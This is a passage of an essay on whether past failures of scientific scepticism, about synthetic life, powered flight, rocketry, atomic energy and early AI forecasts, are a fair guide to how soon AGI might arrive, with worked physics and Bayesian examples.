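| 2010 | A bacterium controlled by a synthetic genome | 182 |

Nobody has yet built a living cell from non-living parts. The closest attempt is SpudCell, which Kate Adamala, Aaron Engelhart and their teams announced in July 2026. It is a membrane bag containing DNA and 36 purified components that read the DNA and make proteins. It fuses with smaller bags carrying supplies, grows, and copies its DNA. To divide, it makes proteins that crowd together on its surface until the membrane splits. According to the University of Minnesota's *World's first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle* (2026), a variant that grew faster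 outnumbered the original after five generations. Adamala said this proved that growth and replication "do not need a mysterious magical spark".

But SpudCell is not alive by any definition, according to Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* (2026). It cannot build ribosomes, the structures that make proteins, so the researchers supply them from the bacterium *E. coli*. Scientific American's *Did scientists just create synthetic life?* reports that only about 30% of the cells still have the whole genome after five rounds of division. In the experiments over several generations, the researchers split the cells mechanically instead of relying on the cell's own way of dividing, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *« SpudCell », quand la cellule devient un système d'ingénierie*. A determined vitalist could also repeat the objection that Wöhler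 foresaw in 1828, because some of the ingredients came from living things.

A chemist in 1828 could have rejected vitalism, predicted that nobody would build a living cell in that century or the next, and been right about both. Someone can likewise be sure that minds are mechanical and still expect a long wait for AGI.

The delay can't be used to forecast progress in AI, though. Nineteenth-century biology had few researchers and poor instruments, while AI has enormous budgets and increasingly does its own research. Most of the dates in the table also mark when people explained how some part of life works, and AI developers often build things before they can explain them. Wöhler made urea 104 years before Hans Krebs and Kurt Henseleit found out how the liver makes it, which is by a completely different route. Similarly, language models write proofs and programs although no one knows how brains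 produce them. A sceptic can answer that general intelligence is more like a whole cell, whose parts have to keep working together, than like one compound. Adamala's team started with components that mostly worked already in other laboratories, and had great difficulty getting them to work in the same bag.

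## Early flight and what its sceptics got wrong

Biologists took more than a century after Wöhler synthesised urea to explain how living things work, but the sceptics about flight were proved wrong much sooner. Two of the most quoted attacks on flying machines appeared in October 1903, and Orville and Wilbur Wright flew one that December. People who expect AGI soon often cite these sceptics, and often misquote them. The original texts contain some good physics, and their mistakes are specific enough to compare with the arguments about AI.

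### What the sceptics wrote

Joseph Le Conte, a geologist at the University of California, set out one of the clearest arguments in *Popular Science Monthly* in November 1888. It went roughly like this:

1. No flying bird weighs much more than 50 pounds, so evolution has reached a limit there.
2. For its weight, muscle is a better engine than anything people can hope to build.
3. So no flying machine can weigh much more than 50 pounds.
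4. A machine with an engine, fuel and a pilot must weigh at least 300 pounds.
5. So no such machine can fly.

Premise 1 is about right for living birds, although some pterosaurs probably weighed more than 400 pounds and flew. Premise 2 was a guess about future engines that proved wrong within a few years. This guess closely resembles the claim that the brain is too efficient for chips to match.

Lord Kelvin gave no argument for his scepticism. In December 1896 he replied to a letter from Baden Baden-Powell, an army officer who was trying to revive Britain's Aeronautical Society, that he had not "the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning", according to Quotewise. The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a radio series, shortens this to a lack of faith "in flight", which omits the exception for balloons. Books of failed predictions instead quote a blunter line, "Heavier-than-air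 flying machines are impossible", which they date to 1895 without giving a source.

The most serious sceptic was the astronomer Simon Newcomb. He wrote about flight in McClure's Magazine in September 1901 and in The Independent in October 1903, and later combined parts of the two articles in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*. In his most famous sentence, he wrote that it seemed to him practically proved that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force" could carry people long distances through the air. By 1911 the sentence was circulating in altered form. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* has him "consider" the proof complete, but he had written that it "seems to the writer" complete.

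People who quote the sentence usually leave out the next one, where Newcomb allows that flight might come with a material a hundred times as strong as steel or a way to reverse gravity. Including it is fairer to him, but he was still wrong, because the Wrights used spruce, muslin, steel wire and a petrol engine, all of which he knew about. He still doubted the future of flight in 1908, according to The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908).

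The New York Times published *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* (1903) on 9 October, two days after a full-size machine by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac. The editorial writer reasoned from evolution that if a bird with rudimentary wings needs a thousand years to become a good flier, and a bird with no wings needs ten thousand, then mathematicians and mechanics might need one million to ten million years to build a machine that flies. EAA's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* (2019) is about how badly this forecast failed. Its title is the number of days in a million years minus the 69 between the editorial and the Wrights' first powered flight.

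EAA's quotation ends before the editorial's condition that inventors would also have to eliminate "the existing relation between weight and strength" in their materials. So the writer shared Newcomb's physical objection, and the prediction of millions of years was at least partly a joke. The newspaper published a separate editorial on 10 December, after Langley's machine had failed again. The passage in Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011) urges Langley to stop wasting time and money on airships, but gives no date for flight.

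Even Wilbur Wright appears in lists of failed prophets, for telling Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The source is a speech he gave in Paris in November 1908, in which he made fun of his own forecasting. He was much more hopeful when he spoke to engineers in September 1901. According to HackerNoon's text of *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, he said that inventors already knew how to build good enough wings and engines, and that only balance and steering remained to be solved. He predicted that "the age of flying machines will have arrived" once someone solved that problem.

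### The square-cube argument

In *Is the Airship Coming?*, Newcomb based his case on a law of scale. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its volume and weight by eight (2³) but its wing area by only four (2²), so each square metre of wing has to hold up twice as much weight.

To see what this does to performance, start with the modern equation for level flight, in which lift equals weight:

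W = ½ρv²SC.

W is the weight, ρ the density of the air, v the speed through the air and S the wing area. C is the lift coefficient, a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. If a machine has length ℓ and keeps the same shape, W grows as ℓ³ and S as ℓ², so

v ∝ √(W ÷ S) ∝ √ℓ.

Power is drag multiplied by speed. For a given shape at a given angle, drag is a fixed fraction of weight, so the power needed per pound grows as √ℓ, as speed does. A machine twice as long has to fly 1.41 times as fast and needs 1.41 times as much power per pound.

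In his *Conclusion* (1894) to *Progress in Flying Machines*, the engineer Octave Chanute gave figures of 0.44 square feet of wing per pound and about 66 miles an hour for a duck, treating its wings as flat planes. A 2.6-pound duck enlarged to 750 pounds, the weight of the Wrights' machine with its pilot, would be 6.6 times as long and would have to fly at about 170 miles an hour, with 2.6 times the power per pound.

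Newcomb made the problem look worse than it is by leaving out the extra speed of a larger machine. He imagined a watchmaker's toy that could lift a button, and then doubled its size. Suppose the toy weighs 1 gram and its wings can hold up 3 grams. At double the size and the same speed, it weighs 8 grams and can hold up 12. After another doubling, it weighs 64 grams and can hold up only 48, so it can't fly. But if its speed rises by a factor of 1.41 with each doubling, its wings can hold up 24 grams and then 192, which is three times its weight at both sizes.

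Newcomb knew that speed increases lift. In the later article he wrote that a tilted plane could bear any weight if it moved fast enough, but he couldn't see how the pilot would stop. Slowing down would reduce the lift, and the machine would drop.

### Where the reasoning failed

The law of scale was sound, and Newcomb limited it to machines built "on the same model". He accepted Alexander Graham Bell's point that an inventor could get round it by changing the design as the machine grew, but he underestimated how much a better design could do.

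The Wrights' Flyer had 510 square feet of wing, or 0.68 square feet per pound. That is about 1.5 times as much wing per pound as the duck had, although the Flyer weighed nearly 300 times as much. It could therefore fly at about 31 miles an hour instead of 170. Its wings were cloth stretched over thin wooden frames, and the cloth didn't have to be thicker for a longer wing.

Newcomb thought the obstacle was the lack of a suitable metal. He wanted a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick that was as stiff as a board and weighed no more than a ton. Aluminium nearly meets the weight limit, at about 1.1 tonnes, but a sheet that thin flops. The Flyer needed no new material because it got its stiffness from the way ordinary ones were arranged. It had one wing above the other, braced with struts and diagonal wires like the sides of a bridge.

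He could have avoided one of his mistakes even then. He wrote that a flying machine would fall like a wounded bird the moment its engine failed, but the German engineer Otto Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides in the 1890s with no engine. An aeroplane that loses power can also glide, and the pilot can land it at a moderate speed on flat ground.

The scale law also helps to explain Langley's failure. His full-size machine was an enlarged version of a steam-powered model that had flown more than half a mile in 1896, and many engineers have since judged that the bigger frame was too weak. The law still applies to airliners. A loaded Boeing 747 puts about 100 times as much weight on each square metre of wing as the Flyer did, so it has to fly fast and needs a long runway. Newcomb was right that flight gets harder as machines get larger, but wrong that engineers could not overcome the difficulty.

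Optimists misjudged this too. Chanute believed people would fly, perhaps soon, but he concluded from the same law that flying machines would seldom carry more than ten passengers. He was also sure they could never carry even light, valuable freight at rates close to those of ships and trains.

### What the Wrights solved

The brothers made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio. Their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated with the usual formula,

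lift = k × S × v² × C.

Engineers used 0.005 for k, a constant for air pressure, with force in pounds, area in square feet and speed in miles per hour. The values of C, the lift coefficient, came from Lilienthal's measurements. That autumn the Wrights built a wooden wind tunnel six feet long and tested about 200 miniature wings in it. They made a balance from hacksaw blades and bicycle-spoke wire that compared the lift of each wing with the pressure of the same wind on small flat plates. They could therefore measure C directly without knowing the exact wind speed.

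The Wright brothers found that Lilienthal's figures were roughly right for his wings but didn't fit theirs, which had a different outline and a flatter curve. From their glider trials, they calculated that the Smeaton coefficient, k, was about 0.0033, which by itself cut the expected lift by a third. Their wind tunnel tests showed that long, narrow wings performed better than short, broad ones. They used these results to design their 1902 glider, which produced about as much lift as they had calculated.

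Control was harder. An aircraft can turn about three axes: its nose can go up or down (pitch), one wing can drop (roll), and its nose can swing left or right (yaw). Lilienthal had balanced by shifting his body, and in 1896 he died after losing control in a gust. Chanute hoped for a machine that would balance itself. The Wrights wanted the pilot to balance it continuously, as a cyclist does.

The Wright brothers controlled pitch with a small movable surface in front of the wings. For roll, the pilot pulled wires that twisted the wings, so one side met the air at a steeper angle and rose. But the rising side also had more drag, which swung the nose the wrong way, and the glider sometimes slid sideways into the sand. The brothers fixed this with a movable rudder at the back. They made between 700 and 1,000 glides in the autumn of 1902.

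When the Wright brothers needed an engine, their mechanic, Charlie Taylor, built one in about six weeks. It produced 12 horsepower and weighed about 180 pounds. The brothers found no usable theory of propellers, so they treated a propeller as a wing moving in a circle and designed it from their wind tunnel data. The propeller turned about three quarters of the engine's power into thrust.

The Flyer's figures can go straight into the lift equation. It weighed about 340 kilograms with its pilot, a force of 3,340 newtons, and had 47.4 square metres of wing. At 14 metres a second in cold sea-level air, with a density of about 1.3 kilograms per cubic metre, it needed

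C = 2 × 3,340 ÷ (1.3 × 14² × 47.4) ≈ 0.55.

A gently curved wing reaches a lift coefficient of 0.55 at an angle of a few degrees. At half the speed, it would need a coefficient of 2.2, which is more than such a wing can produce.

The Flyer had only just enough power to fly. Three quarters of its engine's 12 horsepower is about 6,700 watts, which at 14 metres a second gives a thrust of 480 newtons. The Flyer could therefore stay up only if its drag was less than about a seventh of its weight. On 17 December 1903 its first flight lasted 12 seconds and its longest lasted 59. By October 1905 the Wrights could fly 24 miles without landing.

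### Kokotajlo's argument from birds and planes

Kokotajlo published his comparison between flight and AI in January 2021. He writes mostly about transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Such AI might not need every human ability. He invents a debate between Shorty, who expects transformative AI soon, and Longs, who doesn't. They have the same argument twice, once about AI and once about flight.

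| | AI, around 2021 | Flight, in the late 1800s |
|---|---|---|
| Shorty's starting point | Brains are giant neural networks, so a giant artificial network could reach human level | Birds are winged creatures that paddle through the air, so a winged machine that does the same could fly |
| Longs's objection | Brains probably learn by a different rule, chemistry inside the cells may matter, and brains can adapt to damage | Birds flap their wings, air moving between the feathers may matter, and birds regrow feathers and flesh |
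| Shorty's milestone | A network as big as a human brain, trained for as long as a human lifetime | An engine that matches the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle |
| Longs's reply | Nobody knows why brains learn from so little data, and evolution needed billions of generations to make them | Nobody knows how birds soar without flapping or steer without crashing, and evolution needed billions of generations to make them |

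In both conversations Shorty expects success within a few years of the milestone. Longs thinks "there will be lots of details to work out" is a huge understatement.

Kokotajlo suspected that power-to-weight ratio was the key variable in flight before he had any data, then hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect figures for historical engines. In the graph, the ratio rises over time, and the first aeroplane appears at about the point where engines match bird muscle. He concludes that insight and experiment determined who flew first, but engines determined the decade in which it happened. He says the data are incomplete, many of the steam figures include the weight of a whole locomotive, and the line for birds comes from one species.

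Kokotajlo mainly argues against the claim that advanced AI must be far off because the brain is complex, mysterious or efficient in a way AI is not. He answers that brains would look like this even if AI were easy. Even if a simple network ten times the size of a brain would be enough, evolution wouldn't have produced one, because a brain that big would use ten times the energy and couldn't get through the birth canal. A childhood ten times as long would give an animal more chances to be eaten. Evolution acts on millions of individuals anyway, so it can produce intricate ways to save neurons. Some of the brain's complexity may also be there to make animals want food and offspring, and an AI doesn't need those desires.

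The point is easier to see with numbers. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds according to how much more likely it is on one hypothesis than on the other:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if AI is easy) ÷ P(evidence if AI is hard).

Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard, and the probability that the brain would be complicated is 95% if AI is easy and 99% if it is hard. Observing that the brain is complicated then changes the odds that AI is easy from 1 to 0.95 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.96, which lowers the probability from 50% to 49%. These numbers are illustrative, but any two probabilities that are close together give a similar result.

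An objection can still succeed if the missing property is necessary for transformative AI and researchers are unlikely to find it soon after they have enough size and training time. Kokotajlo thinks someone might make a decent case of this kind about learning from little data, though the version he wrote didn't persuade him.

He treats the flight precedent as only weak evidence for his milestone and would like to know whether other inventions with a model in nature followed the same pattern.

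### Power or control

Chanute's figures can be used to test the claim that engines determined when powered flight became possible. They give engine weight per horsepower, so lower is better. The two petrol engines at the bottom come from other historical records.

| Source of power | Pounds per horsepower |
|---|---|
| Lightest electric motors in use, 1890 | 130 |
| Lightest gas engines in use, 1890 | 88 |
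| Lightest steam engines in use, 1890 | 60 |
| Bird muscle in ordinary flight | 20 |
| Lawrence Hargrave's steam engine, by 1894 | 10.7 |
| Hiram Maxim's steam engine, by 1894 | 8 |
| Bird muscle while rising, for a short time | 5 to 6 |
| The Wrights' petrol engine, 1903 | about 15 |
| Langley's petrol engine, 1903 | about 4 |

Engines produced more power for their weight than the muscle of a cruising bird at least nine years before the Wrights flew, and small engines may have done so much earlier. Scientific American's *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* describes a steam engine of just over one horsepower that weighed 13 pounds with its boiler, but without water or fuel. Maxim's engine still fell short of a bird's brief burst of power at takeoff, while Langley's passed that standard. The date when engines matched birds therefore depends on which figure for bird power a forecaster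 picks, and Kokotajlo's graph can't show which one to use.

Engines were clearly the main obstacle to flight for most of the nineteenth century. At 60 pounds per horsepower, a 12-horsepower engine would have weighed 720 pounds, almost as much as the entire Flyer with its pilot. In the decade before the Wrights' first flight, the main obstacle was control. In 1894, Chanute called balance the most important and difficult remaining problem. Wilbur Wright said much the same in 1901, citing an 8,000-pound machine that had lifted itself but crashed because its operators couldn't balance or steer it. Langley's engine had four times the power of the Wrights', but his aircraft crashed into a river twice with its pilot aboard.

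The history of flight partly supports Kokotajlo. Once engines were good enough, the other problems took about a decade to solve, which is longer than Shorty's "few years" but much shorter than the wait Longs expected. It might have taken longer without people who worked on control, since most of the Wrights' rivals were not trying to solve that problem in the same way.

Kokotajlo thinks more power would eventually have made up for missing insight. He suggests that with engines a hundred times as powerful, someone could have built a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and a low centre of gravity. The extra power could have lifted such a craft, but someone would probably still have had to work out how to control it. When a craft like that tilts, its rotors tilt with it and push it sideways, and hanging the weight lower does not turn it upright again. Modern multirotor drones stay level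 because a computer keeps adjusting the motors.

### Whether anyone could have known what mattered

At least one person identified power-to-weight ratio as the thing to measure fifty years before powered flight, so its importance was not clear only in hindsight. In *Flying*, a May 1853 letter in Scientific American, a subscriber asked naturalists to measure the power of birds relative to their weight. The subscriber wrote that any machine with a lower ratio "must inevitably fail", and that a proper understanding of this would end many baseless projects.

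Comparing a machine's weight per horsepower with a bird's was a good test of whether the machine could fly. Passing was necessary, or close to it, but not sufficient. Chanute later estimated, partly by guesswork, that a flying pigeon supports about 77 pounds per horsepower. The Flyer weighed 750 pounds and had 12 horsepower, or about 62 pounds per horsepower, so it passed by a small margin. Langley's machine, at roughly 15 pounds per horsepower, passed easily but still failed to fly.

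Chanute came even closer. He estimated that an aeroplane could hold up 100 pounds per horsepower and that its engine could make up half of that weight, so an engine weighing 50 pounds per horsepower might be light enough. Because taking off needs extra power and his estimates were uncertain, he said only that flight looked possible with engines of 10 or 15 pounds per horsepower. The Wrights' engine was at the upper end of that range. Nine years before the first flight, a reader of Chanute's book could have known how light an engine had to be for its power, that such engines existed, and that the main problem left was balance.

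His list of ten problems also shows how easily an expert can mistake a desirable feature for a necessary one. He thought an adequate flying machine would have to take off under all conditions, and he called it vital that the machine could land safely anywhere. Most aeroplanes still can't do either, so people build runways for them. An AI developer might likewise make up for a human ability that its system lacks by changing how people organise the work.

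It's harder to say whether Kokotajlo has found the right variables for AI. He gives no argument that size and training time are the ones that matter, and deliberately leaves open how to measure them. An engineer in 1894 could weigh an engine and measure its power, whereas estimates of the brain's computing power differ by many orders of magnitude.

Whether AI has already reached the milestone depends on the measure. The largest training runs are now probably about a thousand times Davidson and colleagues' figure for a lifetime of learning. At 4.2 times a year, they would have taken just under five years to grow that much, so AI would have passed the milestone in about 2022, and Shorty's few years would be nearly over. But the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, so if one parameter corresponds to one synapse, a network with five trillion parameters would still be 20 to 200 times too small.

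### Staying in the air as a test

Anyone could watch an attempted flight, but inventors still argued about what counted as success. The French engineer Clément Ader's steam-powered machine left the ground for about 50 metres in 1890, and the Smithsonian spent decades promoting Langley's machine as the first one *capable* of flight. Orville Wright responded that a machine had to carry a person, rise by its own power, fly forward without losing speed, and land at a point as high as where it started. The last two conditions rule out a jump and a glide downhill. By 1909, when pilots were crossing the English Channel, nobody needed these conditions to see that people could fly.

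AGI has no agreed test comparable to sustained flight, and the usual tests are easier to game. A language model can sometimes do well on an exam because it has memorised the answers, so a high score needs interpretation in a way that a 24-mile flight did not. The nearest equivalent would be AI systems doing whole jobs for months without relying on people to fix their mistakes. That would be as public as flight, but it would take longer to observe, and some employers might delay using the systems for reasons unrelated to ability. A sceptic of AGI could therefore stay unconvinced for much longer than Newcomb's readers could.

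### Flying without feathers

Kenneth Ford and Patrick Hayes, two AI researchers, have used flight since the 1990s to argue that AI shouldn't try to imitate people. They think the Turing test misdirected AI research as a fascination with feathers and flapping misdirected early aviation. In a talk abstract from Auburn University, Ford says the Wrights instead asked about lift, stability and how an aircraft turns. The laws of aerodynamics apply to any wing, and he thinks laws of thought likewise apply to any reasoner, whether human, machine or a combination of the two. He suggests that computation may play the role of air in this analogy.

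If they are right, we can learn little about what AI can do from a list of ways it differs from a brain. Designing an aeroplane to pass for a pigeon would make it a worse aeroplane. This comparison weakens Stiefel and Coggan's complaint about simplified neurons.

Not everyone who thought about flight before the Wright brothers had flapping wings in mind. George Cayley had separated lift from propulsion by 1799, and even the sceptic Simon Newcomb assumed fixed wings. The Wrights did watch birds closely, and Wilbur thought buzzards kept their balance by twisting the tips of their wings. The brothers copied that feature because it solved their own problem of balance, and ignored the rest.

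No one has yet found Ford's laws of thought. Engineers can use the lift equation to work out whether a new wing will hold up a given weight before anyone builds it, but AI developers can't use scaling laws to predict which new abilities a larger model will have. Today's language models also first learn by imitating an enormous amount of human writing, although developers then train them on problems with checkable answers.

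## Whether past failures of scepticism are a fair guide

People who cite vitalism and early flight chose those cases because the sceptics lost. *If Anyone Builds It* treats such cases as part of a centuries-long "winning streak" for people who guess that engineers will eventually do what nature does. But we can't judge that record without also counting the times the guess was wrong.

Books of failed predictions leave out the sceptics who were right. When an expert calls something impossible, the remark becomes famous if the thing later happens, but hardly anyone remembers the remark or the proposal if it never does. A list of refuted sceptics can therefore show that confident experts are sometimes wrong, but not how often.

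Past failures of scepticism are better evidence that a natural phenomenon has a physical explanation than that a proposed invention will work. Scientists have explained a great many phenomena without needing a non-physical force, so the only possible counterexamples are those nobody has explained yet, such as consciousness. Proposed inventions have a much worse record, since many were never built, or were built and then failed.

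### Denials that held

In 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines or solutions to three ancient ruler-and-compasses problems: squaring the circle, trisecting an angle and doubling a cube. Physicists did not establish the conservation of energy until the 1840s, and the last proof that the geometry problems are insoluble came in 1882. All four denials have held for 250 years. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) point out in *How We're Predicting AI* that a denial like the one about perpetual motion is a real prediction, because anyone who accepts it expects a future without such machines.

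Fusion power is possible but very late. Homi Bhabha, who ran India's atomic energy programme, predicted in 1955 that people would learn to control fusion within twenty years. In 1983 Lawrence Lidsky, a nuclear engineer at MIT, argued in *The Trouble with Fusion* that a reactor would be so large, complicated and expensive that power companies wouldn't want one even if it worked, and he has been right so far. In December 2022 a laser laboratory in California got 3.15 megajoules out of a fuel pellet after putting in 2.05, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid.

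Flying cars and supersonic airliners both worked. Moulton Taylor's Aerocar, a car with detachable wings, first flew in 1949, and American regulators certified it in 1956, but he built only six. Concorde carried paying passengers from 1976 to 2003, but airlines flew only fourteen. Congress stopped funding an American rival in 1971, after opponents argued that it would be deafening and lose money. A sceptic in 1960 who said that ordinary people would not be using either machine by the end of the century would still have been right.

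### Clarke's two kinds of failure

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke compiled the best-known collection of mistaken denials. *Hazards of Prophecy* (Clarke, 1962) divides them into failures of nerve and failures of imagination. In a failure of nerve, experts have all the facts they need but can't accept what follows from them. In a failure of imagination, they reason well from what they know, but nobody has yet discovered the most important fact.

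Arthur C. Clarke counts Newcomb's argument against flight among his examples of "failures of nerve", and he found others in the early days of rocketry. In 1926 a professor named A. W. Bickerton calculated that a gram of matter needs 15,180 calories to escape the Earth's gravity, while a gram of nitroglycerine releases fewer than 1,500. He concluded that the explosive could not escape even without a cargo. His figures were about right, but the fuel doesn't have to escape. A rocket can burn it near the Earth and give the energy to a much smaller payload, as a Soviet rocket did when it sent a probe to the moon in 1959.

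The Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated in 1941 that bringing one pound back from the moon would take a rocket weighing a million tons. Clarke put the true figure at about one ton. Campbell's mathematics was correct, but he had assumed an inefficient route and such slow acceleration that the rocket would burn most of its fuel working against gravity at low altitude.

Another astronomer, William Pickering, made a similar mistake about aeroplanes a few years after they began to fly. The power an aeroplane needs to overcome air resistance rises with the cube of its speed. If 30 horsepower gave 40 miles an hour, he reasoned, 100 miles an hour would take

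30 × (100 ÷ 40)³ ≈ 470 horsepower.

That is correct for an aeroplane whose shape never changes. But designers made their aeroplanes more streamlined, and in 1912 Jules Védrines reached 100 miles an hour with 140 horsepower.

Clarke gives the philosopher Auguste Comte as an example of a failure of imagination. Comte wrote in 1835 that we could never know what the stars are made of. About 25 years later, scientists were identifying chemical elements from the colours in starlight. Clarke thought nobody could have foreseen the instrument that made this possible, so he blamed Comte less than he blamed Newcomb.

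Clarke drew strong conclusions from these cases. Under Clarke's Law, a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is "very probably wrong". He also claimed that people will achieve anything theoretically possible if they want it enough. That claim is hard to test, because a believer can explain any failure by saying that people didn't want it enough. Clarke also sometimes expected too much of the future. In an article written around 1970 about life in 2001, he predicted that ultra-intelligent machines would "probably" exist by that year, and suggested that people might soon breed clever chimpanzees to do the housework.

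### Rutherford and Szilard

Clarke's other main example of a failure of imagination is Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus. On 11 September 1933, Rutherford told a scientific meeting that talk of using atomic energy was "moonshine". According to Badash (1986), he carefully limited this claim to the means and knowledge available at the time. Newspapers were less careful, and the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported him as saying that experiments had disproved the whole idea of using atomic energy.

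He had good reasons. Experimenters were firing protons at nuclei, which repelled the protons because both have a positive charge. Most missed, and the experiments used far more energy than they released.

The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times*. By the account in American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, he thought of a way round the problem later that day at a London street corner, though the Nuclear Secrecy Blog notes that people dispute the exact timing. A neutron has no charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it. If some element released two neutrons each time it absorbed one, those two could release four, and the number would double at every step. After 81 doublings there would be

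2⁸¹ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ neutrons,

almost one for every atom in a kilogram of uranium.

Szilard did not know which element would behave like this, and few people took him seriously. Physicists discovered fission, the splitting of uranium by neutrons, more than five years later. Even then, when Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi about a chain reaction, Fermi answered "Nuts!" He explained that he meant a remote possibility, about 10%, according to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* (If Anyone Builds It). Fermi led the team that produced the first chain reaction on 2 December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech.

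Rutherford was literally right, since nobody could have used atomic energy with the methods of 1933, but his remark was a poor guide to the next ten years. Someone who says that today's AI methods will never produce AGI could likewise be right about the methods and still be surprised by how soon AGI arrives. Atomic energy may have been developed unusually quickly, though. Clarke thought that harnessing it might have taken most of a century without the war, and the physicists who then expected controlled fusion within twenty years were badly wrong.

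### Which grounds have held up

Clarke also cites Vannevar Bush, who had directed American science during the war. In December 1945 Bush told a Senate committee that an accurate 3,000-mile missile would be impossible "for many years". The Soviet Union flew an intercontinental missile in 1957.

| What someone denied | Ground for the denial | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perpetual motion (1775) | Law of nature | Held for 250 years |
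| Knowing what stars are made of (Comte, 1835) | Ignorance of any method | Overturned after about 25 years |
| Practical aeroplanes (Newcomb, 1901) | Engineering estimate | Overturned after 2 years |
| Reaching the moon (Bickerton, 1926) | Engineering estimate | Overturned after 33 years |
| Using atomic energy (Rutherford, 1933) | Ignorance of a mechanism | Overturned after 9 years |
| Intercontinental missiles (Bush, 1945) | Engineering estimate | Overturned after 12 years |
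| Profitable supersonic airliners (opponents in Congress, 1971) | Engineering and cost estimate | Held for 55 years |
| Fusion power that companies want to buy (Lidsky, 1983) | Engineering and cost estimate | Held for 43 years so far |

Eight hand-picked cases can't give a success rate, but they suggest which grounds for scepticism are reliable. A law of nature is an excellent ground if it forbids the goal itself. Bickerton also appealed to physics, but his calculation ruled out only one way of reaching the moon. Engineering estimates have a mixed record. The ones in this list that failed were about whether anybody could build the thing, while those that held were mostly about whether anybody would pay for it.

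Both denials from ignorance in the table turned out to be wrong, and so did vitalism, though that took far longer. This kind of denial probably looks less reliable than it is, because people collect quotations from sceptics who were wrong and not from those who are still right. For example, Newcomb mentioned that a way to reverse gravity might make flight possible, and nobody knows how to do that even now.

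Arguments against AGI rest on all these kinds of grounds. Penrose and van Rooij's group appeal to theorems, which would be as strong as a law of nature if they ruled out AGI. Their critics reply that the theorem covers only some of the ways to reach the goal, which is the same reply that defeats Bickerton. Dettmers, like Stiefel and Coggan, offers engineering estimates. Someone who can't see how a machine could think is arguing from ignorance.

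Kokotajlo says flight would be strong evidence for a short wait if it turned out to be typical of inventions that copy something in nature. It would also help to know how long technologies took to arrive after experts called them impossible, and how many never arrived, but nobody seems to have published a systematic count.

### A worked example

Invented numbers can show what such a count would do. Suppose that 200 technologies were once proposed, that 100 of them eventually arrived and that 100 never did. Before hearing from any experts, we would give a technology from this group a 50% chance. Suppose experts denied 20 of those that arrived and 80 of those that didn't, on these grounds:

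| Ground for the denial | Arrived | Never arrived | Chance that a denied technology arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of a mechanism | 15 | 15 | 50% |
| Anything else | 5 | 65 | 7% |
| All denials | 20 | 80 | 20% |

By Bayes' rule, the odds after a denial are

(100 ÷ 100) × (20/100 ÷ 80/100) = 1 to 4,

which is a 20% chance. An author could fill a book with the 20 embarrassing mistakes, and a denial would still be good evidence that a technology won't come. Now suppose we had forgotten about flight and add it to the list. The chance rises from 20 in 100 to 21 in 101, or from 20% to 20.8%.

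The result is different for denials from ignorance. In the example, experts were as likely to make one about a technology that arrived as about one that didn't, so the denial leaves the chance at 50%, where it started. The history of refuted sceptics can therefore do little more than give us a reason to ignore a weak objection to AGI. It would make AGI more likely than it seemed before anyone objected only if experts were more likely to deny a technology that later arrived than one that didn't. Clarke's Law implies that they are, but Clarke based it on a collection of technologies that arrived.

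The example also leaves out timing. If only 5 of the 15 successes in the top row came within ten years of the denial, the chance of success in that time is 5 ÷ 30, or 17%.

### Early forecasts of AI

For a long time, the famous failed predictions about AI were made by optimists. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. He also wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". People usually date this second prediction to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), in a study for Open Philanthropy, traced it to 1960.

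Muehlhauser doubts that this was a forecast of AGI, because Herbert Simon added that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving machinery. That reading seems too generous. Comparative advantage means that it is more efficient to give people some jobs than others, which can be true even when machines can do every job. But some early hype is a misquotation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

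Other experts of the time were more cautious. In a survey of 67 computer scientists published in 1973, 42% thought human-level AI was more than 50 years away, and only 27% expected it within 20. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the methods of the day would not produce human-level AI. Muehlhauser thinks he was largely right, and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus often wrote that "digital computers" could not do something when he meant computers programmed in the style of the 1960s. His claims held for those programs, but extending them to all later programs would have been a mistake.

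Armstrong and Sotala tried to study such forecasts systematically, using a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of those dates to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and he and Sotala compared the experts' predictions with the non-experts'.

The experts' predictions often differed by fifty years. Of their 62 predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that expertise helped. They had expected this, because people rarely become good at a task without feedback, and no forecaster had ever seen a human-level AI arrive. They also found little support for the popular theory that forecasters expect AI just before their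 own deaths.

This study, which sceptics sometimes cite as evidence that AI forecasts come too early, couldn't have found anything else. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so the only forecasts that could be tested were those for earlier dates, such as 1990, and all of them had failed. A new forecast also isn't wrong just because it resembles old ones, since people who always say "in twenty years" will eventually be right.

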